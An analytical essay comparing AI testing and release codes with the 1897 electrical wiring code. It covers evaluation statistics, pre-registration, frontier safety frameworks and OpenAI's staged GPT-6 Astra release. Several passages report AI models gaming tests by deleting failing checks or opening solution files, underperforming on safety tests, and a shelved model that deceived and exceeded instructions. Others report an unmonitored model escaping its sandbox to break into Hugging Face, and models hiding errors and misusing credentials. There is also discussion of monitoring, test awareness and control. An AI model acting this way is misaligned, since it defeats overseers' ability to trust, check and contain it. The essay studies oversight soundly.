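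The network also tells evaluators to keep the tasks they use for tuning separate from those they use for the final score, which makes this rule harder to satisfy. Evaluators usually try different prompts and settings to get the best from a model, and if they do so on the tasks they later report, they will probably overstate what it can do. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five tasks for a first look, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and only 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

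A company with 100 exercises might therefore report on 25. If the model solved 16 of them, it would score 64 per cent with a confidence interval from 45 to 83, which is nearly useless for deciding whether the model had reached 70. To have 100 exercises in the final set at those proportions, the company would need between 333 and 500 altogether. The network adds that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set matters more.

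The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, and often they are not. Researchers at Google DeepMind found 740 copies or near-copies, 212 of them exact, among the questions of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for AI models, according to *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), an issue of AI Evaluation Digest's monthly newsletter. In the extreme case where the 100 exercises were 50 pairs of duplicates, the interval around 62 would run from about 48 to 76, and a reader told only that there were 100 tasks could not detect the duplication.

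### A compliant report can still mislead

An inspector could check the interval in a minute with a calculator, but could not tell from the calculation whether the company had run the whole test ten times and published only the lowest score.

With the mix of exercises above, scores on the same 100 exercises vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The lowest of ten runs would typically score about 57, with a confidence interval from 47 to 67. The company could then report that its model was below the threshold, with correct arithmetic and a proper confidence interval. A company that wanted to advertise its model's hacking skill to security firms could instead publish the highest run.

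Pre-registration is the usual defence against this in psychology and medicine. The researcher writes down the plan, including how many runs there will be and how the results will be combined, and files it with a date before collecting any data. Carro and colleagues put this at the centre of PREP-Eval, which has six phases:

1. Set the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success.
2. Choose the test method and the analysis, and justify both.
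3. Write a project plan, circulate it for comment and file it in a time-stamped repository.
4. Run a pilot, then collect and clean the full data.
5. Carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. Draw conclusions, and complete the registration by explaining every departure from the plan.

The protocol allows changes if testers record them. A tester who finds a broken exercise in the pilot can drop it, and readers can judge whether the reason was good. Under this procedure, the company with ten runs would have had to commit to reporting either one run or the average of ten. If it had published the lowest result instead, readers would have seen an unexplained departure from the protocol.

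A company could still run the test privately first and register the plan afterwards. The network's definition of pre-registration addresses this for outside evaluators, who should decide on the experiments and even draft the report before they start work with the model. A developer always has access to its model, so the registration date proves much less for its own tests. The six recorded uses of PREP-Eval also do not establish how well it would work under commercial pressure, because its designers chose them as illustrations. One was a search for prompts that lead GPT-3, a model from 2020, to make false statements.

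As the other safeguard, the network asks evaluators to log every input and output, the versions of the model and the test code, the company that served the model, and all the settings, and to label each run as debugging, development or final. A complete set of logs would expose the nine unpublished runs, but an inspector would still have to trust that the set was complete.

### What testers publish

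Reuel and colleagues proposed a format and built a tool that gathers published results from existing databases and flags missing information. They applied the tool to about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, spanning 5,816 models and 635 tests. Their framework covers an evaluation's design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication. Testers do not have to fill in every field, because the designers believed earlier forms and checklists had failed by demanding too much work.

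In 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the outsiders gave 16.6 per cent of these settings and the developers gave none. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and test, only one party reported a score. Where several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold about half the time.

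Some of these gaps may exist only in the databases, which might have missed a setting that a company mentioned in a long report. The finding that half of all repeated measurements disagree also comes from the small minority of tests that more than one organisation reported. Even so, an outsider cannot check a developer's score when the settings are missing and nobody else has measured it.

A more specialised format is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for how developers report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Nobody in this field wants the full test published, so testers have to decide what to hold back. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for the greatest possible openness about purpose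 and method, but secrecy about dangerous test material and ways to defeat safeguards. The institute's post, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED), is meant to apply to developers, government agencies and independent researchers.

A second reason for secrecy is that developers can train on a public test, deliberately or not, which raises scores without making the model more capable. The network notes that keeping the questions or answers private lowers this risk. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of AI companies, customers, regulators and testers and found that private tests brought scores closer to customers' real satisfaction in most cases but took them further away in a few. Such a simulation can only suggest what to look for. The drafters of the 1897 wiring code did not face this problem, because an electrician who memorized the table of wire sizes did safer work.

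Another gap is in how tests are updated. The National Electrical Code has a new edition every three years. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build safety tests for AI, found no agreed norms for when to revise or retire a test. Its findings suggest that companies update their internal safety tests using records of real use and attacks by their own testers, but rarely tell outsiders how.

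### The same test, run again

Suppose a regulator repeats the company's 100 exercises instead of relying on paperwork, and gets a score of 55. With the mix of exercises assumed above, two correctly conducted runs can differ by eight or nine points by chance, so the result does not show that the company misreported its score. Wiring inspectors did not have this problem because they only compared the number on a fuse with a table.

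The network warns that results vary even when the deliberate randomness in a model's answers is turned off, for instance because the company running the model processes requests in batches. Two companies can also serve the same model with materially different abilities, because one may have compressed it to save money or set a lower limit on how much text it can read. The network advises evaluators to start with a few tasks and compare the results with published scores. This helps to catch a badly degraded model but relies on the published scores being right.

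Larger gaps come from the harness, the software that feeds questions to the model, collects its answers and scores them. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores on supposedly identical tests can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Researchers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, found conflicting results for the same LLaMA model on the MMLU test and, after a long investigation, traced the difference to the harness. If the company's 62 came from one harness and the regulator used another, the regulator might well get 45 or 80.

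The model doing the marking can also skew the result. EUDAIMONIA, a test described by AI Evaluation Digest, grades 22 models on how well they avoid behaving like a clingy partner. One of Anthropic's Claude models decides every violation, and Claude models came first in four of the nine categories. They may be better at this, or the marker may favour them. To find out, someone has to compare the marker's verdicts with human ones on a sample of answers, as the network recommends.

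Models can also pass tests by taking shortcuts. The network's examples include searching the web for the answers, deleting the checks that a program keeps failing, and opening a solution file left in the test environment. Each of these counts as a pass, and a tester would find it only by reading the record of the run. When there are thousands of runs, evaluators use other AI models to scan the records, and then have to check those models' results against human readers'.

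The Frontier Model Forum thinks replication is still worth the expense when a result is surprising or close to a threshold. It reports that replication often turns up errors in the original test or shows that small changes to a prompt alter the score. It also says outsiders often cannot repeat a test exactly, for reasons including cost, commercial secrets and models that do not behave the same way twice. Cost should matter less as computing gets cheaper, and companies could settle the problem of secrecy by agreement. Because models vary between runs, a sensible code would require two results to be compatible given their stated uncertainty, rather than identical. The rule about confidence intervals would then matter more than it seems to, since without them nobody can tell ordinary variation from a false report.

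### Models that notice the test

Unlike a wire under inspection, an AI model may pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an oddly tidy scenario or a fictional company name, and behave differently. This matters to a different degree in tests of what a model can do than in alignment evaluations, which test whether it behaves as its developers intend, for example by not deceiving people or exceeding its permissions.

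The effect on a capability test is limited, because a model that suspects its hacking skill is being tested can distort the score mainly by doing worse than it could. This seems to happen. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) notes that the *International AI Safety Report* of that month cited evidence that some models underperform in safety tests. But the developer can reduce this distortion through better elicitation, and a model that solves an exercise has shown that it has the skill required.

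Alignment evaluations are harder to trust, because a model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. They are also among the tests the network left out of its document.

A model might reason that it could be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. Testers can investigate this by comparing its behaviour in conversations where it raises the possibility with its behaviour in those where it does not, but they need enough conversations of both kinds. Suppose a model raised the possibility in 96 per cent of 500 test conversations, leaving only 20 in which it did not. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 20, its true rate of bad behaviour in such conversations could be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The 20 might also be unusual in other ways, such as being very short.

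Test awareness also affects the tests the network covers, so the network advises that if a model mentions it may be in a test, evaluators should report this with the results and discuss how it might affect them. This is better than leaving it out, but the network concedes that a model may be aware of the test without mentioning it. How to measure unspoken awareness is still an open research question.

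A more practical response is to make tests look less like tests. AI Evaluation Digest reports that OpenAI had the model produce the next turn in recorded conversations, instead of building an artificial environment. The results often carried over to the simulated environments. The newsletter presents lower cost as the method's main advantage, but real conversations should also contain fewer signs that reveal a test. The method probably works less well for rare and dangerous situations, which ordinary conversations seldom include.

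Testing can also continue after release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluators to draw on incidents and records of real use, mainly because a one-off check goes out of date as the system changes. These records also show how the model behaves outside a test, although any harm they record has already happened.

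### On whose terms outsiders test

Much of the difficulty in checking a result would matter less if evaluators with no stake in it ran the tests. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes three jobs they can do. They can confirm the developer's work by rerunning the hacking exercises or checking whether the exercises measure real attacks. They can test the same claim with their own methods, including attempts to get past the safeguards. Or they can supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, in biology for instance, which makes them closer to contractors than to inspectors. In the Forum's account, the developer chooses which job the evaluators do, when they do it and how thorough it is.

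OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says evaluators should disclose the system tested, the tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. Early tests often treated a model as a chatbot that answered questions, but models now work with tools for hours, so a longer list makes sense. A report containing all five items would let a second evaluator repeat most of the work. OpenAI says its testing with the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, followed these principles and led to concrete improvements in its systems. But these are instructions to evaluators from a company they test, and equipment makers lost their vote on the wiring rules in 1896 over the same kind of conflict of interest.

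AEF-1 sets conditions on an evaluator's access, pay and recusal. They are meant to make test results believable, and do not cover how to run a test. An evaluator who sees only the public version of a model cannot tell what it would do without its safeguards. Pay that depends on the result gives an evaluator a reason to reach the one the developer wants. The recusal condition covers evaluators who, for example, own shares in the developer.

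Kalkar and colleagues see a consensus emerging on conditions of this kind but say that practice falls short of them. Developers decide what outsiders may test, limit their access to details of the model and sometimes give them very little time. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that do or promote independent evaluation and would gain from stronger rules, so they may overstate the problems a little. But their account fits the Forum's own description of who decides what outsiders may test.

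Testing codes would also tie each finding to one version of a system in one use. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an outside check. A socket's listing is limited in a similar way. The Singapore institute has started on the equivalent for AI by advising on how to test a whole system instead of the model alone.

### Twenty-seven practices and a disagreement

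Because there were so many partial codes, Evals-Consensus set out to find what people in the field could agree on. It used the Delphi method, in which organisers poll experts anonymously, show them the group's answers and poll them again. Anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous one, and nobody has to defend an earlier position in public. The organisers wrote their protocol in advance, as PREP-Eval recommends for tests, and included people from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. The work drew on the literature review behind Evaluation Cards, and one of that paper's co-authors belongs to Evals-Consensus.

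According to AI Evaluation Digest, the group published its guidance in June 2026, after the polling and a public consultation, with a statement of support signed by people and organisations around the world. The guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations.

A summary on the news site Digg appears to give the study's results. Over two rounds, participants from four groups agreed on 27 practices. They disagreed about whether an outsider should have to confirm readiness or the people doing the work can judge it themselves.

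Agreement on 27 practices is an achievement in a field where testers use the word "benchmark" in different ways. It shows what the participants endorse, but the audit by Reuel and colleagues shows that published results fall far short of even basic reporting. The participants may also have been keener on good practice than most testers, since the newsletter had invited readers to volunteer.

The disagreement is about outside checks, not about how to test well. A developer can accept all 27 practices and still be the only judge of whether it has followed them, and an outside check would end that. People could reasonably oppose such a check because it would cost money, delay releases and require more qualified evaluators than now exist. The fire insurers who published the 1897 code never had to settle this question with the wiremen, because they sent their own inspectors.

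## Codes for releasing and running AI models

Testing an AI model protects people only if the results change what the company does with it. The main documents that link test results to company decisions are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes the risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of ability. METR, the non-profit evaluator, proposed the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

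A finished model is a file of numbers on the company's computers. Before releasing it to the public, the company has to decide whether its abilities call for safeguards, build any that are needed, approve the release and choose who gets access first. After the release, the company has to watch how the model behaves, report serious incidents and be able to stop the model.

### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

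OpenAI described most of these steps publicly when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rules came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. A model is Critical at hacking if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

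The dates below come from four posts OpenAI published in 2026: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, *Path to Astra* and *Safety overview*.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and began monitoring all its use of tools |
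| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of models meant for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not show otherwise. It follows the same practice under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document, from May 2026, that it wrote to meet legal requirements.

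The evidence came from several tests. Astra solved all of ExploitBench, a set of exercises in attacking known software flaws, but its training data might have included some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

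The first safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with hacking, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. About one attempt in twelve still got through. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky, but repeated attempts could still succeed, so it also uses separate programs to look for signs of misuse.

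A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide on approval, and a committee of the board oversees them. The framework does not call for anyone outside the company to agree.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in short stages. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations got the model first and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking abilities for longer, at first to a small group of testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says early access was meant to let businesses fix weaknesses in their own systems, and compares it with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. A few days is not much time for a large company to repair its software, so the longer restriction on hacking abilities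 probably mattered more.

Once customers are using Astra, a monitoring system checks its reasoning and actions and stops activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues, while in software that other companies have built on Astra, the task ends.

OpenAI has an incident response plan that covers investigation, containment and any reports the law requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not state when OpenAI would withdraw a model already on sale. This gap is notable because a company that runs its models on its own servers can withdraw one far more easily than a manufacturer can recall installed sockets.

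### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cover the same topics as OpenAI's documents. The table uses the latest versions. For Google, it also uses Google DeepMind's overview of its framework and a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
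|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Misuse; a combined category for misbehaving models and automated AI research |
| Thresholds | Descriptions of what a model could do or help someone do | Three tiers of ability for most risks | Ability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards |
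| Safeguards | For weapons, at least as strong as its present ones, such as filters on dangerous requests | Whatever reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Plans prepared in advance; a new security standard covering insiders and well-resourced groups |
| Outside checks | Aims to have independent experts review its risk reports | "May" seek outside experts' views | Involves outsiders "where required or appropriate" |

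The companies are most alike in the last row, where none of the phrases requires a company to let an outsider stop a release. Anthropic goes furthest, by planning outside reviews of documents it publishes. According to the newsletter analysis, Google's update improved its framework overall, but the new governance section is thin and the framework still depends on internal judgement.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to define a threshold exactly. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and methods three times as good, for a ninefold gain, so doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold gain in one year.

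The arithmetic is clear, but Anthropic has to estimate how fast the field would have moved in a normal year without AI's help. Nobody can observe that once every laboratory is using AI, so two honest engineers could disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold. The 1897 wiring code avoided this problem because it specified both the fuse and the wire in numbers. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

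### Rules to follow and rules to check

Engineers could follow parts of these documents as a checklist. OpenAI's August rules are the clearest example. They require monitoring for certain kinds of work. If the monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

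| Written rule | Can an engineer follow it as written? | Could an outsider tell if the company skipped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor all reinforcement learning and testing that uses tools, for models at least as capable as Sol (OpenAI) | Yes | Not without the company's logs |
| Pause if nobody can clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes (OpenAI) | Yes | Not without the company's logs |
| Decide whether a model has reached a risk tier (OpenAI) | Only by using judgement | Partly, from published test results |
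| Argue strongly that a model will not help people cause a catastrophe (Anthropic, recommended for the whole industry) | Only by using judgement | Partly, by assessing the argument if the company publishes it |
| Publish major changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days (OpenAI) | Yes | Usually |

The exact rules mostly govern work inside the company, where outsiders cannot see it. Outsiders can see mainly paperwork, and the rules for it have exceptions. OpenAI promises to consider every six months whether the safety report on its most capable models needs an update, but it will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models every few weeks could use that exception often.

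OpenAI has since added more exact rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, which divides its safeguards between research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that training runs without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. An outside inspector could check this time limit if OpenAI allowed access.

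Shared documents are less exact. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has published reports on thresholds, capability assessments and mitigations alongside its report on outside assessors. These reports help a company's staff write a framework, but they are guidance, not a checklist. OpenAI has promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support.

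The closest thing to a joint checklist is *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which cybersecurity agencies in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued in April 2024 for organisations that run models built by someone else. One of its steps is to confirm that the model's files are genuine, for example with a checksum. This is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Two people who check the same file get the same answer, as two inspectors did with a fuse. A matching checksum shows that the file is the one the developer supplied, but not that the model is safe.

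### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not meet a safety standard. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the company had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help. A tendency to exceed instructions is especially dangerous in such a model.

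The decision was a real sacrifice for OpenAI, so it is good evidence that test results can change the company's release schedule. The sacrifice was smaller than it might have been, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, a very capable model that had gone on sale only 25 days earlier.

It is less clear which written rule OpenAI applied. Its published thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI calls most of them exploratory, and they measure a model's ability to deceive, not how often it does so. The "bar" in Jain's account therefore seems to have been an internal standard with no published figure. If OpenAI had released the model anyway, an outsider would have found it very hard to prove that the company had broken its own rules.

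On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. A safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

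### A test without a monitor

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists sandboxes, closed environments with restricted internet access, among the company's security measures. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got out of its sandbox during a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the breach by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI says it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run that used tools. At the time, the public version of its models had stronger safeguards than the version in its own laboratory, and OpenAI believes from later tests that those safeguards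 would have prevented the break-in.

This was probably not a breach of the *Preparedness Framework*, which required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, a rating OpenAI had not given this model. A fuse protects a wire whether or not the electrician expects an overload, but a rule that starts with the company's estimate of the danger applies no safeguard if that estimate is too low. The engineers can then follow the rule exactly while the model breaks into another company.

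OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring for every training or testing run that involves tools and a model at least as capable as Sol, which partly removes the dependence on estimates. The company also paused some training, isolated risky work from the internet and tested its models on imitations of the Hugging Face situation. Without production safeguards, Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did.

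The new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a company in a hurry has a reason to skip it. Power companies had a similar reason to send one lineman instead of two. OpenAI has made monitoring compulsory, but it can change that rule at any time.

### Promises that became weaker

Companies have also openly loosened their frameworks. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's stated policy until April 2025 was to release no model that presented more than a "medium risk". Its new framework that month dropped this limit and allowed the release of more dangerous models if they had adequate safeguards. On a plain reading, the old limit would have blocked GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI could have argued that its safeguards reduced the remaining risk to medium.

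OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, The Decoder reported. Its conditions included first confirming that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. Some safety experts praised the clearer risk categories and the attention to models that evade safeguards, while others were worried.

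Anthropic made the larger change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The first version of the policy included a promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

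In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The two can differ a great deal. For example, for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security that can withstand well-funded attackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use.

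Anthropic replies that one company's pause would not make the world safer if others kept going, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose influence. It has kept some commitments that apply if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. The argument has force, since careful wiring contractors in the 1890s also had careless rivals who charged less. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them is bound. Insurers dealt with this problem in wiring by imposing the code on careful and careless contractors alike. Anthropic also thinks that third parties should ideally govern all the leading developers.

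Both companies explained their changes, so outsiders could at least see them, but frequent revision makes it harder to hold a company to any one text. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, far more often than the National Electrical Code is revised. Some of that speed is justified because models change much faster than wire does. However, electricians could not change the rules their work was inspected against, whereas Anthropic can revise its own policy.

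### Measuring whether companies comply

Researchers have measured what companies promise in their frameworks much more thoroughly than whether they keep those promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and who is responsible for managing them. The researchers, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

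A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that scores are low partly because the study compares a new field with industries that have managed risk for decades. Scoring below 54 per cent is harder to excuse, because every practice needed to reach it is already in at least one company's framework. The study predates the 2026 versions of the frameworks.

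Scores for written frameworks don't show whether engineers follow them, and a company with a vague framework may be careful in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes one study of what companies did, but it covered earlier voluntary commitments rather than the frameworks. Companies had kept these commitments unevenly, doing best on measures for identifying AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and worst on protecting their model files from theft. Part of the difference may be that researchers could check output for watermarks but couldn't see the companies' security.

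The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks remained limited because the frameworks were new, public information was scarce and standard outside audits were lacking. Someone could already do a modest audit by taking each company's last ten releases and comparing the date of every promised document with the date the model went on sale. Compliance with the monitoring rules would be harder to check, since only the company's logs would show whether anyone had turned the monitoring system on.

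For now, outsiders mostly learn of problems in this hidden work when a model harms someone else, as at Hugging Face, or when the company tells them. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that OpenAI disclosed six cases in which unreleased models misbehaved during training or testing, including by hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online. The company began a formal reporting process at the same time, but it still decides which incidents to include.

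## Who is writing the AI codes

Companies that build AI models wrote most of the codes that apply to them. The table sorts the twelve published frontier safety frameworks and nine leading texts on testing and running models by the kind of organization that issued them.

| Issued by | Texts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and their industry body | Twelve frontier safety frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum's reports, OpenAI's playbook for outside testers | 14 |
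| Government bodies | The international network's testing document, NIST's draft AI 800-2, the five-country security guidance | 3 |
| Academic researchers | PREP-Eval, Evaluation Cards | 2 |
| Third-party evaluators | AEF-1 | 1 |
| A mixed panel | The Evals-Consensus guidance | 1 |
| Insurers, unions or customers' groups | None | 0 |

The count is crude, because it gives one company's framework the same weight as a text that ten governments' institutes agreed on. Still, the contrast with wiring is clear. In 1896 equipment makers had no vote on the rules, and insurers held three of the seven drafting seats, whereas an AI company drafts and approves its own framework, which governs only that company.

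Individual authors are hard to count because companies and government bodies mostly publish under the organisation's name. It is easier to sort the speakers at an October 2024 workshop on outside testing, described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Of the twelve speakers, four worked for companies that build or host AI models, two for firms that run bug-hunting programmes and two for policy organisations. Two were university researchers, one came from a US government agency, and one ran a non-profit evaluator. None came from an insurer or a union. The organisers chose the speakers, and the workshop did not draft a code, so this is only a rough guide to who takes part in writing AI codes.

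An author's employer is also a weak guide to the author's interests, because people change jobs. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, describe their careers. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests other companies' models. A few years earlier, Wang would have counted as a government author and Balesni as an outside evaluator. These moves spread knowledge, but they also mean an evaluator may be judging a future employer.

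### Professional codes of ethics

Computing has older codes that apply to individuals. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists and programmers, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 1992 and 2018. Wright (2007), in *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity*, quotes the 1992 version, which commits members to evaluate computer systems and their risks thoroughly. Wright also quotes a 1999 joint code of the ACM and IEEE, which makes software engineers responsible for "detecting, correcting, and reporting errors".

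Those duties cover much of what a tester of AI models ought to do, but they are too general for anyone to check whether a member has met them. The joint ACM/IEEE-CS *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* warns in its preamble that, without details, aspirations "can become high sounding but empty".

IEEE, which publishes the safety code for power lines, took a more procedural approach in *IEEE 7000* (2021). Engineers who follow it work out whom a system will affect and what those people value, then turn the answers into design requirements. An auditor could check that they took these steps. The standard does not set a level of risk at which a company must stop.

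*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined starting work as a lead developer and considered 11 dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted online. The researchers told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM's code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. For each dilemma, participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

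Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any answer. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which software detected an emissions test and cut the car's pollution only during the test. A company that wants its AI model to pass a safety test could be tempted to do something similar.

| Group | Willing to write test-evading software after seeing the code | Willing without seeing it |
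|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

With groups of this size, a gap of up to about 19 percentage points between the two sets of professionals could be due to chance. The experiment therefore counts against a large effect but could easily have missed a modest one. It also measured only what people said they would do in a questionnaire, with no manager or deadline involved. Several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical choices where a code was present, though others found no effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes more firmly that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions, but it relies partly on this experiment.

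Knowing about a real case seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so the story may not have caused the difference.

Only 39 of the 105 professional developers had heard of the ACM and knew that it had a code of ethics. Deadline pressure probably matters too, and a code of ethics does not extend deadlines. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) reports a survey in which 14 of the 22 respondents who put release deadlines first said that this interfered with ethical considerations, though 22 is a small group.

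### What unions have asked for

Electricians' unions made the wiring code part of training and contracts. Unions have much less reach among AI engineers. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, cites federal figures showing that 3.7 per cent of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs are unionised, against about 10 per cent in other jobs. Good pay and share options are part of the reason.

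The Communications Workers of America (CWA) has made the most progress on AI, though for video game workers. CODE-CWA, the union's campaign to organise technology and games workers, announced a tentative agreement for 376 workers at ZeniMax, a games company owned by Microsoft. Under the agreement, ZeniMax must tell the union when AI may affect members' work, and bargain over the effects if asked. Its uses of AI must also be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent and accountable.

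These six principles closely match the ones Microsoft had already published. The union had made a company's voluntary code a term of a contract, much as British clients did when they wrote the wiring rules into their specifications. Engadget's *ZeniMax and Microsoft ratify union agreement* reports that the ZeniMax workers later ratified a full contract. CWA District 2-13's *Nothing Stops a Blizzard* announces a similar contract, with rules on AI, for more than 60 testers at Blizzard.

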